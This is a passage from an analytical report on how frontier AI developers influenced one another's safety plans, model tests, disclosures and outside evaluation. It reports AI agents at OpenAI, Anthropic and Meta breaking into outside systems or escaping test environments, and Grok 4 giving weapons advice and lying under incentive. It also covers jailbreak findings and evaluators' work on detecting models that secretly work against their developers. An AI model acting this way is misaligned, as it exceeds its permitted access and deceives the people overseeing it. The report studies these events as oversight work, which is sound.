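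Peach Bottom and Thurrock suggest that a company or council can ignore its peers until someone with legal power steps in. AI developers are only partly subject to such a power. The US government showed that it can act on a rival's finding when it suspended Fable 5. But the NRC had its own inspectors at the plants and could judge whether INPO was right, whereas the Center for AI Standards and Innovation depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. A government that cannot check warnings properly may ignore a serious one or overreact to a minor one.

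Access would be the hardest part for AI developers to copy. American nuclear utilities mostly had regional monopolies in INPO's early years, so an engineer who learned how another company ran its reactor could not use the knowledge to take its customers. Councils don't compete for customers either. Chemical companies do, and their programme never let one company inspect another. Reviewers got the deepest access only where the organisations had little to fear from each other as competitors, which is a reason to doubt that OpenAI would let Anthropic's staff spend two weeks in its offices.

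Fear for a shared reputation applies more readily to AI developers, and gives them the same reason to set up a joint programme that nuclear operators had after Three Mile Island. That motive does not ensure that the programme will reduce the danger, since the chemical industry started Responsible Care for the same reason.

Timing is a smaller obstacle than it looks. An AI developer may replace a model within the ten months that a council's reviewers wait before returning, but its working habits last longer, and much of what INPO inspects is the way people work. For example, a visitor who asked to see Anthropic's biological weapons filters working on contractors' conversations could have found the gap at almost any time in the eleven months it lasted.

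Reviewers can also miss a danger because it is outside the agreed scope of the review, as the height of the sea wall was at Fukushima. The draft agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic had this kind of gap because it left out unreleased models.

The finding that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution was possible only because the law made every plant, member or not, report its emissions in the same way. King and Lenox note that in many industries a study like theirs would be almost impossible. AI is currently one of those industries, because developers choose most of their own tests and change them often. All the largest American developers except xAI are also already in the Frontier Model Forum, so there are almost no nonmembers to compare them with.

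## Whether rivals' safety plans changed one another

Safety plans are a good place to look for one rival's influence on another, because developers date them and some log every change. Twenty companies have promised to publish a plan under the Seoul commitments, and fourteen of them do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Members' plans can therefore be compared with those of outsiders, which the nuclear industry lacked.

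### How the plans spread

Anthropic published the first safety plan on 19 September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its plan on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. By March 2025 twelve companies had a plan, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR found the same twelve in December 2025, and there seems to be no later full count.

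METR drew its list of nine common elements from the plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so those three naturally contain them all. To show how far the ideas spread, the table shows how many of the nine later companies' plans contained each element.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure for updating the plan | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | 7 | 9 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 8 | 9 |
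| Protection of model weights | 8 | 8 |
| Capability thresholds | 6 | 6 |
| Timing of tests | 6 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 5 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 4 | 5 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 4 | 4 |

The later companies readily adopted elements that took little effort, such as a procedure for updating the plan. Only about half set conditions for halting development or promised to test the full extent of a model's abilities, two of the elements most likely to delay a product.

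The plans became slightly more alike in structure between the two counts, but not in the dangers they covered. In April 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of its plan because it thought the danger did not fit the plan's definition of severe harm. By December Google DeepMind had added harmful manipulation, which is much the same danger, to its own plan. The companies reached these opposite conclusions even though each had good reason to read the other's plan.

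### Why the other companies published

Four kinds of evidence help show whether one company's plan influenced another's: the plans' dates, the reasons the companies gave, any distinctive wording the plans share, and a comparison with companies that made the same promise or faced the same law but had less contact with rivals. Dates alone prove little, because two companies may be responding to the same outside pressure.

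Anthropic (2026) claims that its plan encouraged others, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones "within a few months". OpenAI took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight. Both were already preparing plans in late October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic published. By then the British government had asked them about capability thresholds, and METR had proposed the general idea. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) credits METR's proposal and "industry best practices" without naming Anthropic. The evidence that Anthropic's plan led either company to write its own is therefore weak, although the plan may have hurried them.

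Companies published their policies in October 2023, within weeks of the British request and just before the summit, which is strong evidence that the request led them to publish. But most of what they published was not yet a full safety plan, so the request explains the later plans less well.

There is strong evidence that the Seoul commitments prompted the nine later companies to publish their plans. All nine had signed the commitments, which set the February 2025 summit in Paris as the deadline. Several published close to that date, including xAI, which dated its draft 20 February. However, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published a plan: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

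Comparing these signatories by membership in the Frontier Model Forum gives a rough test of whether peer contact affects the publication of safety plans. Excluding Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had plans before they signed, leaves seventeen companies. All three Forum members among them (Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) published plans, as did six of the fourteen non-members. If the nine plans had been distributed at random among the seventeen companies, all three members would have had one about 12% of the time, so the difference could easily be luck.

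The contents differ more. By December 2025, the three Forum members' plans contained an average of 8.7 of METR's nine elements, and the six outsiders' plans contained an average of six. This gap is weak evidence that contact with rivals improved the plans. Forum members do exchange information, but they are also very large companies with more staff to write such documents. Two of the outsiders, Cohere and NVIDIA, were more concerned with risks in particular uses of AI than with catastrophes, and another, G42, included all nine elements.

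California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice explain much of what companies did in 2026, but not why twelve companies already had plans by March 2025, except to the extent that they expected regulation. OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how its practices fit "emerging legal requirements". The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, an assessment of AI developers by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2026), reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller plans as legal deadlines approached, but that the plans sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

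OpenAI's own safety plan defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its legal document also covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and it restores manipulation as a category, though OpenAI calls its approach to that danger exploratory. OpenAI says it wrote the legal document to comply with the law, which is strong evidence that the law caused these changes.

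Anthropic could still have influenced its rivals indirectly, through legislators. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes developers' plans as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires capability thresholds and a published framework, similar to what Anthropic's plan provided. The evidence for this indirect influence is moderate, because Anthropic's contribution would be hard to separate from METR's or the British government's.

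### What companies borrowed from each other

The best evidence of borrowing is in the footnotes to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI acknowledges that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's updated plan, which had introduced documents with almost the same names six months earlier. It also credits Meta's plan with helping to shape its five criteria for choosing which dangers to track. The evidence is strong in both cases, since a company has little reason to credit a competitor falsely. Meta had scored lowest in the rapid review of 2023, so even a company that reviewers rate poorly can influence a rival's plan.

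Similar wording is less reliable evidence of copying, and on its own it is weak evidence in the two examples here. Microsoft's plan sorts risks into low, medium, high and critical, as OpenAI's first plan did, and Microsoft had referred to OpenAI's unfinished plan in 2023. But security engineers commonly use the same four words to rate software flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI both set a biological threshold at the point where a model helps people with a basic technical background, but Anthropic compared that help with the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI with the tools of 2021. The two companies may have consulted experts who think alike.

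### Marginal-risk clauses

A company that watches its rivals may also find a reason to do less. OpenAI's 2025 plan contains a marginal-risk clause for the case in which another developer releases, or even develops, a system at OpenAI's High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of danger, but only if:

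- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The condition on overall risk is stricter than the comparison with the rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival's model helps an attacker in 60% of attempts and OpenAI's in 5%, and that success with one is independent of success with the other. An attacker who tries each model once gets help with a probability of 62%:

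1 − (0.40 × 0.95) = 0.62

If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until its model helped in 50% of attempts, it would still be more protective than the rival. But the attacker's chance would rise to 80%:

1 − (0.40 × 0.50) = 0.80

But if OpenAI's model helps only attackers whom the rival's model would also have helped, the attacker's chance stays at 60% after the change. OpenAI would therefore have to know how much the two models' weaknesses overlap, and the obvious way to find out is to test the rival's model.

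OpenAI does not seem to have announced any use of this clause. But its plan also lets rivals influence a decision less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The three conditions do not apply to that judgement, so a rival's careless release could make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without any public acknowledgement.

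Several companies' safety plans make allowances for what rivals do. Meta's does so by testing what a model would "uniquely enable". From October 2024, a footnote in Anthropic's plan let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause six months later. Exceptions may spread between plans as safeguards do, but the evidence here is weak, because OpenAI credits nobody for its clause and any competitor might think of it.

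### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with two lists: measures that Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do, and more demanding measures that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

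Anthropic gives three main reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer easily argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

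Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds an argument about collective action. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in response to competitors. It concerns "highly capable" models, roughly those that meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The last row of its table describes a case that the other commitments don't cover.

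| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
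| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| It has no significant lead, and at least one competitor with such a model has weak protections | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

A single careless rival can therefore release Anthropic from its commitment to delay. Amodei said in November 2026 that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so the gap may well describe the real situation. Anthropic also announced that month that it had met its threshold for automated research, so the appendix may soon matter in practice.

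Competitors' behaviour can also make the plan stricter. If a rival showed Anthropic a cheap and clearly better safeguard, Anthropic would have to try to match it. If all its serious rivals could show strong protections, it would have to delay until its own were as good. Anthropic admits that it will often know too little to tell which situation applies, and peer challenge could supply the missing evidence.

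OpenAI's older plan is stricter than Anthropic's in handling that kind of uncertainty. OpenAI needs confirmation that a rival has been careless before it can use its exception, so its normal requirements remain while it is unsure. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only when it has good evidence about its rivals. Without that evidence, it has promised nothing beyond the measures it plans to take in any case.

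Some critics consider the revision a broken promise. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the change, objects that Anthropic's staff had never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did. The commenter is right about the main commitment, although the footnote had already allowed an exception. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot.

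Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a company deciding whether to pause alone. It is a less convincing reason to drop the commitment before any rival had created the problem, because Anthropic could have waited and used its footnote. Anthropic answers that it preferred to admit the difficulty openly. Keeping the old structure and defining the future safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply would have been worse.

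There is strong evidence that concern about competitors shaped Anthropic's revision, since the company says so and wrote an appendix about them. There is only weak evidence that any particular rival's plan prompted it. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in greater freedom, which we would not expect it to mention among its reasons.

### Whether the loosening spread

There is little sign so far that Anthropic's third safety plan has led rivals to weaken theirs, even if its first started a race to the top. OpenAI was still applying its 2025 plan in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time. It had said in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, that it wanted to revise the plan, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. That accident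 is a more likely reason for the revision than Anthropic's new policy.

OpenAI has since made an argument similar to Anthropic's. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI proposed common standards in December 2026, partly so that careful developers would not be at a competitive disadvantage. But the proposal would have developers show sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, so it would tighten the rules for everyone.

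OpenAI may have copied Anthropic's use of a separate document for legal compliance. Anthropic was the first to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety plan, according to Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms thezvi quotes. Calvin objects that the framework contains nothing binding on the use of models inside the company. OpenAI now has two documents as well, but this is weak evidence of copying, because both companies face the same laws and lawyers at each could have seen the advantage of promising a regulator only what the law requires.

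Readers have had a clearer effect on Anthropic's safety policy than its rivals have. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that readers found two passages of version 3.0 unclear and that it rewrote both within six weeks. One passage left unclear whether doubling "the rate of progress" meant progress in AI or the productivity of researchers. The other now states that Anthropic may pause even when its policy does not require it to. This is strong evidence that criticism changed the policy, though the changes were small and Anthropic does not say who the readers were.

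### When plans and practice differ

A company can change its plan without changing what it does. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety plan and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It began tracking the missing techniques and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that hurried tests were worse. Someone who compared only the two versions of the plan would see the looser deadline but miss the improvement in testing.

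A plan can also change practice inside the company that wrote it. Anthropic says its policy led it to build the filters it began using in May 2025 to block help with chemical and biological weapons. This is moderate evidence, because the filters match what the plan required but the account is Anthropic's own. Anthropic also says some other companies have built similar filters, but does not name them or show that they copied the idea. A written requirement did not, however, prevent the eleven-month gap in filtering contractors' conversations.

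Nine months after weakening its written commitment to delay, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He had earlier answered Calvin's criticism of the company's documents by pointing to costly things it had done, such as delaying its Mythos model. These are fair points about Anthropic's conduct, but customers and rivals cannot rely on a voluntary delay in advance as they could on a promised one.

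OpenAI's plan requires it to halt development of a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026 it paused internal work on Astra after its tests suggested that the model might reach that level. The pause is moderate evidence that the plan affected OpenAI's conduct. But it came soon after the break-in at Hugging Face, which *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) treats as a turning point for the company's safeguards, so OpenAI might have stopped even without a plan.

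## Whether criticism, test results and disclosures changed conduct

Developers have also tried to influence one another more directly than through their safety plans. Since July 2025, rivals have criticised xAI for a missing safety report, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, OpenAI has admitted to an accident that its competitors could also have had, and Anthropic has made a costly promise that it wanted the others to match. The order of events is fairly clear in each case, but showing that one company's action caused another's is much harder.

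### The missing report on Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. In the same month its chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and produced a stream of racist and antisemitic messages. Safety researchers at two competitors then criticised the company by name, as Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*.

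Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor. He complained that xAI had published no system card or information about tests for dangerous capabilities, and that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called Grok's release "reckless". He admitted that Google and OpenAI also had problems, but said they at least did some testing before a release and wrote down what they found.

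The two researchers accused xAI of publishing nothing and of testing nothing. People outside the company could confirm only the first. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, responded only to the second, saying it was "false" that the company had done no tests for dangerous capabilities. He may well be right, but readers had no results to judge his claim by.

xAI did publish a report. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives 20 August as the date of its last update, six weeks after the launch and about five weeks after the press took up the story in Nolan (2025), *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. It covers most of what Barak had found missing. xAI put thousands of harmful requests to Grok 4 in six languages and reports that the model answered almost none of them, even with a jailbreak added. On tests of biological knowledge Grok 4 did better than human experts,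 scoring 60% or more on a set of virology questions where the experts scored 22.1%. xAI therefore filtered requests related to biological weapons.

xAI published some unflattering results, which suggests that its disclosure was more than advertising. Grok 4 contradicted its own beliefs on 43% of the questions in a test that gave it a reason to lie, and it carried out 14% of the malicious tasks in a test of AI agents.

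But the card does not settle the argument with Hendrycks, because xAI gives no dates for its tests and the results describe the versions available to customers in August, which may have had safeguards that were missing in July. The model in the card refuses nearly every harmful request, which is hard to reconcile with Barak's description. Either xAI improved Grok 4 after the launch or its test missed the kinds of request Barak had in mind.

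xAI kept publishing model cards, and reused its refusal test in the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (17 November 2025) and the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (7 April 2026). The emphasis may since have moved away from safety. In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI says the document's primary purpose is to detail what the model can do and where it is most useful. In the Grok 4.6 card, it assures customers that it never silently hands their requests to another model. FAR.AI's cheap jailbreak of Grok 4.5 also showed that better documentation did not guarantee better protection.

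Barak and Marks asked for a safety report and xAI produced one, the Grok 4 model card, but xAI doesn't credit any critic in it and was under other pressure to publish. Journalists were also asking for a report, and the "MechaHitler" episode was embarrassing enough that any company would have wanted to show that it took safety seriously. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and xAI mentions in the card that Grok 4 is available in the EU. Business customers probably also influenced xAI, since a company that wants to sell to them needs a card whatever its rivals think. Microsoft, which sells access to Grok 4 through its cloud service, warns buyers on its *Grok 4* page that its own tests found the model "less aligned" than others it offers, and refers them to xAI's card for more information.

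Research published by the critics' employers, Anthropic and OpenAI, seems to have influenced xAI more clearly than the critics' complaints did. xAI measured Grok 4's sycophancy with a test from Anthropic and its persuasiveness with one from OpenAI, and named both companies. It also compares the way it trained Grok 4.20 to refuse requests with a method that OpenAI researchers published in 2024.

### What the 2025 exchange of tests changed

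OpenAI and Anthropic were better placed than xAI to act on criticism, because each received the other's results before the public did. OpenAI's list of what it learned from Anthropic's tests doesn't include any fixes. OpenAI writes that its reasoning models' good performance confirmed its internal findings, and that Anthropic's more unusual scenarios gave "additional confirmation" that OpenAI's models behaved well outside the situations OpenAI normally tests.

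OpenAI points to improvements in GPT-5, but it credits them partly to its own training technique, safe completions, which teaches a model to judge whether its answer would be safe instead of only whether to refuse. Anthropic's tests are also unlikely to have caused the improvements, because the tests ended only a few weeks before the launch, when OpenAI would have settled most of the model's training.

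Anthropic was also not the only outside group that could have influenced GPT-5. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI describes arranging outside assessments of how long the model could work on its own, whether it schemed or deceived, and whether it could help with laboratory work or hacking. If outside criticism did lead to a late change in GPT-5, the criticism could have come from any of these testers.

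Anthropic's account is equally general. Bowman and colleagues write that OpenAI's results helped Anthropic learn about limitations in its own models, without naming a limitation or a change that followed. They also mention that Anthropic was releasing several of its tests for other developers, but describe this work as parallel to the exchange. OpenAI had recommended "specific attention" to how Claude handled factual questions. Anthropic does not appear to have credited any later improvement to that advice.

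Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have attributed a specific change in a model to the other's findings. They may have kept quiet because crediting a rival with finding a fault means admitting that their own staff missed it, and that admission might be used against them in court. But OpenAI had credited Anthropic and Meta in the footnotes of its safety plan four months earlier, so it was not opposed to crediting competitors. Its silence here is weak evidence that it had little to credit Anthropic for.

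The exchange had a clearer effect on the tests. Anthropic says testing OpenAI's models helped it improve its tools, and OpenAI says the exercise gave it a chance to re-examine some of its own evaluations. An unfamiliar model can expose flaws in a test, as Claude did with OpenAI's automatic grader. Each company may have learned as much from reviewing the other as from being reviewed.

### The accidents disclosed in 2026

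In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. This gave every other developer a reason to check whether its own agents had done something similar, even though OpenAI was not criticising anyone else.

Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own before the end of the month, and Meta had followed by late September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation during tests, and Meta disclosed that a model had reached beyond its test environment.

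ITPro writes that the break-in "sparked a wave of admissions" of similar behaviour, but this is the magazine's interpretation, and it quotes neither Anthropic nor Meta as saying so. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic, but he does not explain in that passage what led the company to look for them.

Three companies are very unlikely to have independently discovered the same kind of accident within a few months, but they might have heard about the problem from someone other than OpenAI. ITPro has traced incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to errors involving one outside testing firm, Irregular. If Irregular found such an error in its work for one customer, it would have had good reason to warn the others privately. The best way to distinguish these explanations would be to compare when each accident happened with when the company found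 it. If an accident went unnoticed for months and then came to light within days of OpenAI's announcement, that would suggest the announcement prompted a search.

Outside researchers were also asking for openness. On 28 July, METR published a proposal on how independent investigators could examine such incidents, what access they would need and how they should share the results. OpenAI then let in two people from METR and one from another nonprofit. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

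The clearest procedural change OpenAI announced concerned tests run by outside firms. In a statement on cybersecurity evaluations, it promised to review how it approves risky tests, when it allows testers to connect a model to the internet or lower its safeguards, and how quickly everyone concerned must be told about an incident. It also planned to discuss common practices with other developers, independent evaluators and national AI institutes. The promised review is a small step, but it concerns the kind of failure that several companies had just admitted to.

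These disclosures do not show how common such accidents are. ITPro reports that California's lawsuit against OpenAI describes the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet decided whether that description is fair, but other companies can see from the lawsuit that an admission can be expensive.

A company can also disclose an accident but give an explanation that is too favorable to itself. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents resulted from misconfiguration and were not evidence that Claude had misaligned goals. It later walked this back, according to a critic whom thezvi quotes. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that by September, Amodei attributed the incidents partly to Anthropic's imperfect filtering of faulty training environments. This explanation puts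 more of the responsibility on how Anthropic trains its models.

OpenAI's accident had a further effect on Anthropic, and the evidence for this one is much better because Amodei described it himself. He says he decided that the industry had to slow down because of the speed of recent progress and the attack on Hugging Face. He adds that every frontier developer should "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them" (OAI-HF is his abbreviation for the incident). The first step in his plan was to let outsiders watch Anthropic from the inside.

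### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They would have desks, badges and company computers, and could speak to staff directly. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. He wanted governments to require other developers to give the same access.

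Altman matched Amodei's promise the same day. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he called giving evaluators employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would do it too. He named Amodei and was plainly responding to him. But he also said pacing had been a major topic at OpenAI for several weeks, so Amodei may have hastened a decision OpenAI was already close to making.

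Anthropic announced its first contract on 15 October, just under five weeks later. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified. METR also says its report will describe the limits on its access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

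Only METR has terms this generous. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on the lowest level, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the company's work on chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI took longer than Anthropic and signed weaker terms. On 16 November, about nine weeks after Altman's promise, it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's, using details from CNA, Mother Jones and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

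| Developer and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
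| OpenAI: METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest round of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Saved copies of the model and records of its behaviour from that round | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, tests and results | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
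| OpenAI: Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are serious investigations by capable organisations, but they are not what Altman promised. thezvi points out that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first job Amodei had given embedded evaluators. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

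Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired consider the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls seeing outside auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access. Altman had already promised employee-like access, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The published terms support the researchers' main complaint, though their recent firing means they are not neutral. Goodfire's independence is also open to question, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

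The new contracts look better than earlier arrangements. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, finds that METR had two weeks to evaluate one OpenAI model in November 2025, and that SecureBio had eight days for another in April 2026. Apollo's four months are much longer, even though it did not have access to everyone in the building.

Anthropic started from a higher level. It had begun building its three-level system the year before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR had already used unpublished evidence from Anthropic for a risk report dated February 2026. METR's November study of how fast Anthropic was progressing did not result from the pledge either. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, quoted by ETV Bharat, says the study began well before the embedded evaluators arrived and is separate from their work.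 The pledge therefore built on an existing relationship, but it was a large step, because METR now has people working inside the company.

### What the White House accord explains

Between the promises and the contracts, the US government provided another reason to sign. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Each company agreed to set up four layers of oversight:

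- controls that monitor its models during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. It does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

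When OpenAI announced its four agreements, it cited its commitments under the accord but, as thezvi notes, not Altman's promise. ITPro concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, while OpenAI itself said only that the work supports those commitments. Anthropic's contract also has two origins, Amodei's pledge and the accord, and Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, presents it as fulfilling both. In November, Amodei put the pledge first in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and wrote that the accord had "advocated similar steps".

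The accord came 17 days after Amodei and Altman made their promises, so it is unlikely to explain them. It could explain the contracts, though OpenAI's more fully than Anthropic's. The accord requires an outside evaluator, but it doesn't require giving that evaluator a desk in the office, access similar to an employee's or a right to publish. Anthropic gave METR all three, so the accord alone cannot account for that contract. OpenAI's agreements go little further than what the accord requires, and OpenAI could have signed much the same ones if Amodei had never written his essay.

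The other signatories' conduct could better show whether OpenAI's agreements came mainly from the accord or from its competition with Anthropic. If Google and Meta also bring in assessors for months at a time, the accord will look like the main cause. If they use only brief audits, the competition will look more important. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force, which would make the comparison harder.

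Amodei thinks one company's example can put pressure on others through recruiting. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since AI developers compete fiercely for staff, but Amodei gives no example of a company or practice that changed as a result. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi also worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get the job, in which case rivals would copy it partly in response to a preference that candidates don't have.

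### The four cases compared

The last column of the table rates the evidence that a rival caused the change, not the evidence that the change happened. The fourth case has two rows because the evidence differs between the two companies.

| Case | Size of the change | Speed | Evidence that a rival caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism of Grok 4 | Moderate: xAI published a safety report and continued to do so for later models | Six weeks after the launch | Weak: the press, EU rules and business customers all gave xAI the same reason |
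| The 2025 exchange of tests | Small: better tests, but no credited repair to a model | By the time the reports appeared, about two months after testing began | Strong for the tests, because both companies say so; very weak for the models |
| Disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in | Moderate: Anthropic and Meta disclosed accidents of their own | Anthropic within the month, Meta by late September | Moderate: coincidence is unlikely, but a shared testing firm may have warned them |
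| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Large: METR has staff inside the company and can publish without a veto | Just under five weeks from promise to contract | Moderate: Amodei cites OpenAI's accident, but also the speed of AI progress |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Large as promised, moderate as signed | Promise on the same day, contracts nine weeks later | Strong for the promise, weak for the contracts, which the accord could explain |

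## Running peer review as a standing arrangement

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models once, in 2025, and neither promised to check later whether the other had fixed anything. Several proposals in 2026 would have made such reviews routine. They differ on who would do the reviewing, and most leave it unclear what would happen if a company ignored a warning.

### The proposals of 2026

Musk's proposal is the simplest. In July he suggested that the leading developers hold a call about safety and security every few weeks and give rivals a week or two with each new model before release. The government would step in only if a company was not working on a problem a rival had flagged, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. In September Musk added that rivals would run a test harness, software that runs a set of tests on a model and records the results, on each company's models. He wanted Meta and "three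 or four" Chinese companies to take part as well as xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to La Tercera.

Musk's condition is too easy to satisfy, because a company could release a dangerous model and truthfully say that an engineer was working on the problem. A week or two is also very short, although some outside evaluators have had no more time than that with OpenAI's models.

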